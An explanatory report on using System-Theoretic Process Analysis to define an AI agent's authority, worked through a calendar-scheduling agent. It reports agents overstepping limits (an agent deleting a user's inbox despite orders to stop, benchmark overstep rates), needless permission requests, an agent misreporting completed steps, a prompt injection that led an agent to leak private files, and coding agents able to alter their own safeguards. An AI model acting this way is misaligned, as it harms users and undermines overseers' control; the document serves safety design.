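# System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as a way to set the limits of an AI agent's authority

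## What the method is and what an agent's authority means

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method safety engineers use to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with colleagues for systems in which software, machinery and people interact. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then asks when giving or withholding an instruction would be dangerous. Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents, because anyone who deploys an agent faces a similar question about which actions it may take alone and under which conditions.

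An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each turn, the model decides whether to finish or issue a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as look up a record or send a message. The model reads the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small agent that resolves calendar conflicts. After each edit to the calendar, it looks for clashes and settles them with three tools: `list_events` reads the calendar, `update_event` changes an entry and `send_email` writes to people. The model decides which meeting takes priority, because no programmer has specified this, and it may negotiate by email with the people involved. This freedom is why an agent is used here, but it also means the agent's limits need thought.

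Better models alone do not ensure that agents stay within their authority. The benchmark paper *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested whether agents stay within what their users authorised and found that they overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped about as often in runs that completed the task as in runs that failed, and raising the models' reasoning effort lowered the rate only from 19.3 to 19.1 percent. Some tasks included a deliberate temptation, such as a planted malicious instruction, so the overall rate is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary office work.

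Agents also sometimes ask for permission they don't need. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when users delegate work, counts 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked when it should have gone ahead. People are probably more likely to complain about a lost file than about a needless prompt, so the ratio may not reflect how often each error happens. But the 81 cases are evidence against making the agent ask about everything. Doshi and colleagues add that people who see too many requests for confirmation stop paying attention to them.

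### Authority, capability, permission and responsibility

An agent's authority covers which control actions it may take on its own, on which processes and under which conditions. A control action is a direction that a controller gives to the process it controls. For example, the calendar agent takes a control action when it moves a meeting. Authority differs from the related notions of capability (what the agent can do), permission (what its credentials allow) and responsibility (what people expect it to achieve).

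An incident from February 2026 shows how responsibility, capability, permission and authority differ. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had connected her email inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents. Her instruction, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, was to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent's responsibility was to produce a sensible list. It had the capability to delete mail in bulk, and it had permission because the mail account accepted its commands. It had no authority to delete anything before Yue said so. It started deleting anyway and continued while she typed orders to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* more cautiously records an attempt.

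Yue explained that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more. Her instruction was lost in the process. The limit on the agent's authority had existed only as a sentence in the model's working text, while its permissions were set in the mail account and were unaffected by compaction. If the account had allowed the agent only to read mail, any attempt to do more after the instruction was lost would have failed with an error message.

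An agent's authority can also change while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owner has evaluated and cleared for live trading, on stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can make those assumptions false even if the model, its tools and its credentials are unchanged. The agent's authority should then shrink, perhaps to taking smaller positions or only making recommendations. A human trader might hold back without being told, out of professional judgment or fear of losing the job. Shajari argues that organisations cannot assume an agent will do the same, which is a good reason to write down the conditions under which its authority holds.

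### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. Older hazard analysis methods mostly divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their *STPA Handbook* that this works if the parts behave the same alone as together, no feedback loops connect them, and an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs. It also requires failures to be random events that can be given a probability, and software and people do not fail that way. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Something has to keep the whole system's behaviour within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Accidents happen when that control is inadequate, and a broken part is only one possible cause.

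The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, as the handbook describes it, is another. The spacecraft used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down when very sensitive sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had it start early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, although no sensor, engine or program had failed.

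Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which the calendar agent has an accident of this kind. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when the calendar already holds a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then sends colleagues an email that reveals details of the appointment. The tools for reading the calendar, changing the entry and sending the message all work, and the harm comes from the information that passes between them. The user's approval doesn't prevent the harm because it covered the new time, and nobody had asked about the wording of the email.

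### The four steps

An analysis begins by defining its purpose, starting with the losses it should prevent. Leveson and Thomas say a loss involves something of value to stakeholders, and anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable can count. Examples include death, injury, a failed mission, and a leak of sensitive information. The analyst lists the stakeholders, asks what each one values, and turns each value into a loss. Doshi and colleagues do this for the calendar agent. Its user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value timely word of changes, so late notice is also a loss.

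The analyst works back from the losses to hazards. The handbook defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers rarely control everything that contributes to a loss. The calendar agent's designer cannot control whether Bob opens his mail or whom he tells, but can control whether a message to him contains private details. The hazard is therefore that a message to Bob contains private details, even if he deletes it unread.

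A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants the system to enter. "The agent can send email" is not a hazard, because the agent needs email to do its job. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the system, such as "no message may contain details that its recipient has no right to see".

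The second step is to draw the control structure, a model of the system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions down to the process it directs, and feedback comes back up. The controller uses this feedback to form its beliefs about the process (its process model). Elements with more authority appear higher on the diagram, so the user is above the calendar agent, and the agent is above the calendar and the mail service. An arrow from the user to the agent means that the user has a way to give the agent directions. It does not imply that the agent will obey them, as Yue's case illustrates.

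In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or continuing it for the wrong length of time will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Most of the work is finding these contexts. Leveson and Thomas remark that engineers would never include a control action that was always unsafe, so every entry has to state when the action becomes unsafe. For example, the calendar agent is supposed to move meetings, but moving one is hazardous when half the attendees are already on the train. This step bears most directly on authority, because each context the analyst finds could become a condition on what the agent may do alone.

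In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe the causal factors that can lead to an unsafe control action and to a hazard. The calendar agent might move the wrong meeting because it is working from a list of events that someone has since edited. The handbook's method also includes scenarios in which the controller acts properly but its action isn't carried out correctly, as when the agent orders the right change and the calendar service fails to save it. The remedy depends on the cause. A more strongly worded prompt would have done little to help Yue, because the prompt itself went missing.

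### Where the method comes from, and its rival

STPA draws on systems theory, which engineers took up after the Second World War and first used in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Leveson set out STAMP in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The 2018 handbook, which she wrote with John Thomas, is a tutorial for people carrying out an analysis on a real project. Regulators have also taken an interest. MIT's list of publications on the method includes a 2024 evaluation in which experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and foreign aviation bodies tried it on real systems.

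SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, later issued *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* (2022) for the car industry and extended the guidance to every industry in a 2023 revision. In March 2025 it published a full standard, J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The 42-page document sets the terminology, the steps and the expected deliverables. According to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), a presentation at MIT's STAMP workshop, J3307 covers what an analysis requires, while the earlier recommended practice covers how to do it. The presentation also mentions a new form of the fourth step that Thomas introduced in 2024, so the handbook's guidance on loss scenarios is no longer the latest.

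The standard's statement of scope gives Google Maps as an example, where the controlled process is a virtual map and therefore pure data. This may be the standard's most useful detail for AI agents, because what they control can also be pure data, such as a calendar. So far, however, the few applications to agents are demonstrations. Doshi and colleagues checked a formal model of their approach but had not yet built the software to enforce it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents.

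The alternative way to divide up an agent's work is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into subtasks and adds plans that state when to do each. For the calendar agent, the subtasks might be to find the clash, choose which meeting to move, move it and tell the attendees. A deployer could then grant or refuse authority for each subtask. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation takes more than splitting up a task, because it also assigns responsibility and authority. But the paper is criticizing the rough heuristics that today's agents use to divide up work, and its criticism might well not apply to a careful task analysis with limits written into its plans.

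## The control structure: who directs an AI agent and what the agent directs

A control structure records who can direct whom and what each party finds out afterwards, while a task breakdown lists what has to happen. An agent's authority consists of control actions, so it makes sense to look for that authority in a diagram of those actions.

### The parts of a control loop

The smallest control structure has one controller, one control action and one controlled process. In Leveson and Thomas's running example, an aircraft's automatic brake controller commands the brakes to slow the wheels. The command is the control action, and the brakes are the controlled process. The controller must also pulse the brakes during a skid. It needs feedback to detect the skid, so the designers supply it with the speed of the wheels.

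A controller has two internal parts. Its process model is what it believes about the process and its surroundings, for example that the aircraft has landed. Its control algorithm turns those beliefs into control actions, for example through a rule to brake on landing. For a human controller, engineers usually call these the mental model and operating procedures.

To build the structure, the analyst assigns each controller its responsibilities, then works out which control actions it needs to meet them, what it needs to know, and what feedback would provide that information. Missing feedback can cause problems that seem to have a different cause. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software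 left this movement out, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Restoring the movement was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

An AI agent's control algorithm is mostly a trained neural network steered by written instructions, and nobody can read it as a list of rules. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to controllers trained by trial and error, argues that the method's steps need reinterpreting for such networks. This matters less for drawing the control structure, because the arrows show what a controller can direct, regardless of how it works inside. Safety engineers have represented pilots this way for years.

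The process model causes more difficulty, because an agent's beliefs about the calendar come from its training and the text it is currently working with, and both can be wrong. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares the weaknesses of agents with known causes of human error. An agent with too much information to handle can forget its earlier actions or instructions, much as Summer Yue's agent lost the order not to delete anything. It can also misunderstand its tools, as in an invented example from the paper where a tool labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon.

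An agent's own reports are also feedback for whoever directs it. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may carry out only the first and last of five steps and still report that it completed all five. A user who relies only on the agent's account will then have a wrong process model of the agent.

### Control, influence and the flow of data

Leveson and Thomas reserve the term "control action" for purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually by someone who supervises the process and can step in. A command to open a valve is a control action, but a high temperature reading that makes a controller switch on a fan is not, even though both cause something to happen. Similarly, a pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it.

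This distinction is especially useful for AI agents because a language model receives nearly everything as text. The user's "yes, move it" and the title of a calendar entry go into the same working text, and Doshi and colleagues point out that the output of one tool can affect all the reasoning that follows. They cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

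On a data-flow diagram, which shows where information travels, the user's request and the planted instructions look alike because both are text going into the model. A control structure shows that the request comes down from someone with authority over the agent, while the planted text comes up from below as feedback, which has no authority to direct the agent. The control structure can't stop a model from obeying planted text, but it makes clear that doing so is an error.

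A software architecture diagram also differs from a control structure. It would show the program that runs the model, the calendar service, the mail server and the connections between them, but it could easily leave out the user. A control structure includes people and leaves out most of the equipment that only relays commands. If a drone pilot's command passes through a console, a radio transmitter and a satellite, Leveson and Thomas would start with a single arrow from pilot to drone.

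Analysts of AI systems don't always distinguish control from data flow. Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, examined a system that answers questions about military planning orders. The presentation lists 17 unsafe control actions. In one, the component that turns text into numbers for searching gets the numbers wrong. In others, the search returns irrelevant records or the language model gives a false answer. Most of the 17 are outputs that one component passes to the next. The list served its purpose of matching published measures of model quality to the losses they bear on, and it showed that measures of security were lacking. It would be little help in setting an agent's authority, because a component that only passes data along doesn't direct anything.

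### The calendar agent's structure

Doshi and colleagues name the calendar agent's tools and stakeholders but draw no control structure. Their description suggests a structure like the one below, which adds a deployer (whoever sets the agent up and connects it to the accounts).

| Controller | Controlled process | Control actions | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Agent | Write standing instructions, choose tools, grant or revoke account access, switch the agent off | Logs of tool calls, error reports, complaints |
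| User | Agent | Answer its questions, accept or overrule its proposals | The agent's messages |
| User | Calendar | Add and change events | The calendar display |
| Agent | Calendar | Change an event's time or other details | The list of events, the result of each change |
| Agent | Attendees | Tell them about a change | None through its three tools |

The agent is in the middle of this structure. It is a process controlled by the user and the deployer, and a controller of the calendar and the attendees. Leveson and Thomas place aircraft automation in the same position, between the crew and the machinery. The company that trained the model is also a controller above the agent, though it acts mostly before the agent is set up.

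The attendees count as a controlled process even though Bob can refuse to come at three o'clock, because a control action doesn't imply obedience. An email announcing the new time is a control action because it is meant to change where Bob will be. An email that only asks whether three would suit him is closer to an exchange of information, which is drawn as a sideways arrow. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing a control action with feedback usually does little damage, because a later step will find the same problem. That is reasonable when the aim is to find hazards, but less reassuring when the diagram is meant to set authority, because a direction mislabelled as information could be left off the list of actions that need a limit.

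The agent's downward arrows now show its authority. It may change events on the user's calendar and write to the attendees. The conditions under which it may do so still have to come from the analysis of unsafe control actions. Even so, comparing the arrows with the three tools reveals several things a deployer would want to know.

`list_events` is a tool call but not a control action, because it only collects feedback. Reading can still cause harm, though, since the agent can learn the title of the medical appointment this way and then include it in an email. A deployer therefore also has to check what information the agent receives as feedback, shown by the upward arrows.

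The tool `update_event` covers several control actions. Leveson and Thomas advise labelling arrows by function, for instance "power on/off" instead of "button", so the analyst would list "move a meeting" and "change its description" separately. A deployer might well allow the first and forbid the second, but the tool's name doesn't show that the two can be decided separately.

The description of `send_email` does not restrict recipients to attendees. The agent can therefore do more than the arrow represents, and the deployer can narrow the tool to match the arrow. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of mismatch, where an AI system has more permissions than its task requires, as a hazard in itself.

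The empty cell in the table may be the most useful finding. Doshi and colleagues say the agent may negotiate by email, but none of its three tools reads email. Unless replies reach it some other way, perhaps through the details of the event, the agent can tell Bob that the meeting has moved and never learn that he can't make it. The deployer could add a tool for reading replies, or let the agent announce changes but not negotiate them. The user also gets incomplete feedback, because the calendar shows that the meeting is now at three but not what the agent wrote to Bob.

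### A coding agent inside a company

Larger organisations have more controllers, and these are harder to identify. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, modelled a generic AI company and drew the system boundary around the whole organisation. They used public sources, mainly developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and enacted laws, and filled in some details with assumptions.

The STPA has three controllers. A safety and security oversight function can stop a running copy of the coding agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. A software engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or stop it. The agent itself acts on the company's codebase by writing code and running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system).

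This drawing shows only two actions within the agent's authority, and one of them, "run shell commands", is extremely broad because it can include deleting files, installing programs or sending data elsewhere. Carlucci and colleagues chose a high level of abstraction to keep the model readable. A company that wanted to set limits would have to split the shell-command arrow into much narrower ones.

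Carlucci and colleagues also carried out a Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method that checks whether the control loops are complete in a description of how a system is supposed to run. AI developers don't publish such a description, so they wrote one from the public sources. The resulting model is more detailed than their STPA model. It has 15 controllers: five AI programs such as monitors, four pieces of infrastructure such as the sandbox that confines the agent, and six human roles. Each of its 21 rows records a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it gets.

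The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents say a good deal about monitoring and enforcement, where many of the problems concern adequacy, such as whether a 30-minute delay before human review is short enough for a fast-moving agent. They say much less about who sets policy. Four control actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
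- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The access policy matters most for an agent's authority. The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce the policy, but not who writes it or who would notice if it became too loose. A model's access can expand while it is in service, so someone should keep track of it.

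Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name an executive-level safety officer who can authorise a temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to scale a deployment back. The gap is a little narrower than this suggests, because another row in the same model gives this officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Still, nobody is assigned the important job of pulling back a model that is already in use and has started to look untrustworthy.

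These are all gaps in the public record, and they don't prove that anything is missing in practice. A company could have a capable team with full authority to withdraw a model and never have mentioned it in public. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the silence is notable where the law already imposes a requirement, as California's does for assessing catastrophic risk. An analyst inside the company could probably settle many of the 50 items by asking colleagues.

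### The people who build the model

Both structures so far begin with a finished model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) traced control back to the people who collect the data and train the model. They drew three diagrams for each of three systems: an algorithm that warns Dutch clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The study shows how far a control structure can extend, but it doesn't test one on tool-calling AI agents.

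In the sepsis case, one diagram shows the dataset as the controlled process. Its controllers include the team that collects the data, the team that processes it and the manager of the hospital database, but no patient or doctor appears in it. If the processing team picks the wrong clinical variables, the algorithm may mislead a doctor much later. Rismani and colleagues found that feedback between teams was often missing. Model developers frequently work with data that other people gathered at another time, and have no way to give those people feedback. In the storyboard case, an analyst's safety requirements for the data pass through product managers to the data scientists, but the analyst gets no feedback from the data scientists on whether the data meet them.

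The calendar agent's deployer has a similar problem with the model's developer. The deployer can instruct the agent to keep health details out of emails, but how reliably the agent complies depends partly on training the deployer doesn't control. The developer can change the training but will probably never hear about Bob's meeting. The deployer therefore has reason to put limits in the tools and accounts, where it has control actions.

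Rismani and colleagues also found that an AI system's place in the hierarchy can change while its software stays the same. The sepsis alert is feedback that informs doctors' decisions if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the algorithm is in effect directing them. The same could happen with the calendar agent. When it proposes a new meeting time, the user still decides, but if the company tells staff to accept whatever it proposes, the agent gains authority over them that its permissions don't show.

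Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that dividing everything into control and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. When two coworkers work out a time that suits them both, for example, neither really controls the other, so an arrow in either direction would misdescribe their relationship.

### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that its designers have some control over. A nuclear plant's engineers can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the wind stays outside. For an AI agent, the correct boundary depends on who is doing the analysis. A developer can include the model's training, but a deployer who rents the model has little control over training and has to treat the model's behaviour as something to contain.

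A boundary can also leave out people who could be harmed. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the developer's point of view, and they concede that this seems to understate the stakes, because what the company's systems produce affects society. They left society's losses to a higher-level analysis to keep their own manageable. That is defensible, but someone then has to do the higher-level analysis.

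Control structures are harder still to draw for general-purpose systems. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard, where the artist controls the prompts and the decision to publish. Doshi and colleagues likewise restrict their approach to agents with a specific task, because it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. A deployer with a general assistant would probably do better to draw a separate structure for each job the assistant performs, and to withhold authority for jobs that nobody has analysed.

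### An agent that can change its own permissions

If the deployer lets the calendar agent install new tools, the agent can change which control actions it has. The arrows in the current control diagram then no longer show the full extent of its authority, which in the worst case includes everything the agent could grant itself.

Carlucci and colleagues note that internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards and can technically try to modify it. In their three-controller model, only the engineer changes permissions. This assigns the authority correctly, but an agent that can run shell commands may be able to change permissions anyway. One remedy is to draw the permissions as a separate controlled process, write down who may change them, and check whether any of the agent's existing control actions could affect them.

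Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, offer a way to describe how much an agent can change. They define autonomy as acting without outside intervention under a fixed control architecture, and agency as the authority to alter that architecture while running. They write the alterable elements as

q(t) = {θ(t), α(t), c(t), ζ(t)}

where θ stands for the controller's parameters, α for the choice among available controllers, c for the workflow that connects the components, and ζ for the goal, all at time t. An agent's level of agency depends on which of these it sets for itself:

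- Level 1: it sets none of them and follows a fixed policy.
- Level 2: it adapts its parameters and builds up memory.
- Level 3: it selects among predefined tools and strategies.
- Level 4: it rearranges its workflow.
- Level 5: it revises its goals and can generate new designs.

Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The calendar agent, which chooses among three fixed tools, would be at about level 3. An agent that edits its own permissions doesn't fit on the scale, because Eslami and Yu treat the tool library and the governance constraints as fixed before deployment, even at level 5. They do this because they study what an agent decides while it is running. Fixing both in advance is also a good rule for deployers, who can give an agent wide freedom to rearrange its work as long as it can't rewrite the limits on that freedom.

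*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that evidence about an agent's present behaviour does not certify the agent that will exist after it has changed itself. For the same reason, if an agent can modify itself in deeper ways, the analyst cannot rely on a control structure that was drawn once and never revisited.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. If very capable AI turns out to be uncontrollable, nobody could build an effective control structure for it, and modelling one might have little value. This doubt hardly applies to the calendar agent, because its deployer can revoke its access to the accounts. For a system that nobody could stop, an accurate diagram would show no effective control action from above. This would be useful to know before building the system, but it would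 not help anyone control it afterwards.

### A tool that is itself an agent

Doshi and colleagues mention that an agent's tools can include other agents. For example, the calendar agent might call a travel agent program to rebook a train when a meeting moves. The calendar agent handles this like any other tool call, by sending a request and reading the result.

Anything an AI agent directs belongs in the control structure as a controller, with its own process model and control actions, if it makes decisions. A program that picks the train and pays for the ticket is one example. A calendar service that only stores the time it receives makes no decisions, so the analyst can treat it as part of the path to the calendar. A controller doesn't have to be a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to an AI-assisted tool for hazard analysis, counts the tool's validator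 layer and export gate among the controllers, alongside the language model and the on-call engineer.

The calendar agent can cause anything the travel program will do on request. If the deployer draws the travel program as a simple tool, the diagram shows only one modest control action for the calendar agent, "rebook a train". Refusing the calendar agent a company credit card does little to limit its spending if it can ask another agent that has one to pay.

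## Unsafe control actions: when an agent's action, or its absence, is hazardous

The calendar agent's two downward arrows, for changing events and writing to attendees, have no conditions attached. The agent needs both abilities to do its job, but granting them without conditions would allow the email about the medical appointment. The third step of STPA, identifying unsafe control actions, provides the conditions.

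### The five parts of an entry

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts:

- the source, meaning the controller that can give the action
- the type, which is one of the four described below
- the control action itself, as it appears in the control structure
- the context that makes it unsafe
- a link to one or more hazards

In an aircraft example, the automatic brake controller (source) gives (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal takeoff (context). This is linked to the hazard of slowing down when it is too late to abandon the takeoff safely. An entry for the calendar agent might read: "The agent sends an email about the moved meeting when the email contains details its recipient has no right to see." This entry is linked to the hazard of a leak.

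The context is the hardest part to get right. One common mistake is to give the outcome instead, as in "the agent sends an email that embarrasses the user". Nobody can check for embarrassment before the email goes out, so the entry can't become a limit. Another mistake is to describe what the controller believed. "The agent sends the email when it wrongly thinks Bob knows about the appointment" gives a cause, and causes belong to the next step of the analysis. The entry should state the actual condition, because the email is hazardous whatever the agent believed, and because other software can check a list of recipients but not a belief.

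Published analyses contain these mistakes. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests how well ChatGPT can carry out STPA and, for comparison, reproduces part of an earlier analysis by human experts of automatic emergency brakes in cars. One entry in that analysis reads "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." That is true of any brake, and an engineer could not build anything from it. Qi and colleagues insist that an entry needs all five parts.

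### The four types

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- **Withheld:** the controller doesn't give an action that the situation requires.
- **Given:** the controller gives an action that is hazardous in that situation.
- **Mistimed:** the controller gives a suitable action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- **Wrong duration:** the controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

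Leveson and Thomas describe this list as "provably complete". Its four categories cover every case because a controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But an analyst can fill in all four and still miss the context that matters.

Actions with parameters need extra care under "given", because the amount may be too large or too small, or the direction may be wrong. Tool calls consist largely of parameters. For example, a call to `update_event` has to specify an event and what to change about it. A call that moves the right meeting to the wrong time therefore belongs under "given", as does a call the agent should never have made.

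People setting limits tend to overlook the hazard of withheld actions. A safeguard that blocks an action when it is dangerous can also block it when it is needed. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown. Because reversing thrust in flight is dangerous, the software locked the reversers until it detected a landing, partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the reversers locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

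### Errors, failures and forbidden actions

A control action can be unsafe even when the agent makes no error. For example, the calendar agent might move a meeting exactly as the user asked, but after the other attendees have already set out. Some errors, such as misspelling Bob's name, lead to no hazard. A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it acts unsafely.

Nor does an unsafe action require a component failure. The reverser software worked as its designers had specified.

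A forbidden action is one that somebody has decided to rule out. A company might forbid its agent to email anyone outside the firm, although most such emails would be harmless, and never think to forbid the hazardous email to Bob. A deployer who begins with a list of banned actions will also miss omissions, such as the agent's failure to send a notice it should have sent.

An unsafe control action doesn't have to cause harm every time. Leveson and Thomas assume the worst case in STPA, so they keep an entry in the table even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. The leak therefore stays in the calendar agent's table even if the user reads every email before it goes out. This seems right for agents, because people readily approve requests they have stopped reading.

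### The calendar agent's unsafe actions

The table needs hazards to link to. Doshi and colleagues say that the agent might disclose sensitive details, reschedule a high-priority meeting by mistake or delay news of a change. Four hazards cover most of this:

- **Leak:** a message or calendar entry shows private details to someone with no right to see them.
- **Stale time:** an attendee is relying on a meeting time that is no longer correct.
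- **Double booking:** the user is due in two places at once.
- **Bad slot:** a meeting is at a time when someone it needs can't come.

The table below applies the four types to the agent's two tools for acting. Here the agent uses `update_event` to move a meeting and `send_email` to announce the move.

| Type | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent leaves the noon meeting in place when the user has a fixed appointment at noon (double booking) | The agent sends an attendee no notice when the meeting has moved (stale time) |
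| Given | The agent moves the meeting when someone it needs is busy at the new time (bad slot) | The agent sends an email when it contains private details the recipient has no right to see (leak) |
| Mistimed | The agent moves the meeting after attendees have set out for the old time (stale time) | The agent announces the new time before the calendar has saved it, or after an attendee has set out (stale time) |
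| Wrong duration | Not applicable to one change, which has no duration | Not applicable to one email, but the agent may stop a round of emails when only some attendees have had theirs (stale time) |

The same tool call can be safe in one context and hazardous in another. Moving Bob's meeting from noon to 3 p.m. is safe at 9 a.m. if the user has agreed and everyone is free. The same call is hazardous at 11:45, when a colleague is already in a taxi to the meeting. A filter that examines only the call and its parameters cannot distinguish these cases, because they differ only in context.

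The entries for mistimed actions name an event, such as the calendar saving the change, rather than just saying "too early". John Thomas recommends this precision in his work on the method. In his example, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting vehicle "too early". An engineer can do little with that wording, but can design a system to prevent capture "while the vehicle's thrusters are on".

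Changing a meeting's description with `update_event` needs its own row, because the agent might write "moved because of a medical appointment" there. If the attendees can open the entry, this reveals private information even though the agent sent no email. A deployer who checked only `send_email` for leaks would miss it.

### Listing every context

A table of the four types still depends on somebody thinking of the right contexts. Thomas devised a formal method that makes the search more systematic. He writes a hazardous control action as

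(S, T, CA, C)

where S is the controller, T the type, CA the control action and C the context. In this version T has only two values, provided and not provided. Bad timing can become part of the context, although Thomas keeps separate columns for "too early" and "too late" because he has found that analysts notice more when they have to consider each one.

The context is a combination of values for a few variables that the analyst derives from the hazards. In one of Thomas's examples, a controller for train doors, the hazards include doors opening while the train is moving and passengers being unable to get out in an emergency. The variables therefore include whether the train is moving and whether there is an emergency. The analyst lists every combination and asks, for each one, whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

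For `send_email`, the leak hazard depends on whether the email's content is private and whether the recipient is entitled to see it. The stale-time hazard depends on whether the recipient has already been notified of the new time. These three yes/no variables make eight contexts. The table assumes that the agent has just moved a meeting, the recipient is an attendee, and the agent has a draft email it can send or hold back.

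| Context | Content private? | Recipient entitled to it? | Notice already sent? | Is sending hazardous? | Is withholding hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes (stale time) |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (leak) | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes (leak) | Yes (stale time) |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes (stale time) |
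| 7 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No | No | Yes (stale time) |

Sending is hazardous in two contexts and withholding in four, so a deployer who worried only about leaks would overlook most of the hazardous cases. When the content isn't private, the recipient's entitlement makes no difference, so an analyst could merge those rows. The answers also depend on which hazards the deployer lists. A harmless second notice counts as safe here, but if the deployer treated cluttered inboxes as a loss and added a hazard for them, sending would also be hazardous in contexts 1, 5 and 7.

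In context 4, the medical appointment case, Bob doesn't yet know that the meeting has moved, and the draft that would tell him contains details he has no right to see. Sending it would violate the user's privacy, but if the agent holds it back, Bob will turn up at noon, so no rule about when to send this email can prevent both problems.

Thomas's method detects such conflicts with a consistency check. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) be true if providing the action in context C causes hazard H, and let HNP(H, S, CA, C) be true if not providing it does. For any two hazards H1 and H2, a workable design needs

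HP(H1, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, S, CA, C)

If giving the action causes a hazard in some context, withholding it in that context must not also cause a hazard. Context 4 fails this check, so the deployer has to change the action itself.

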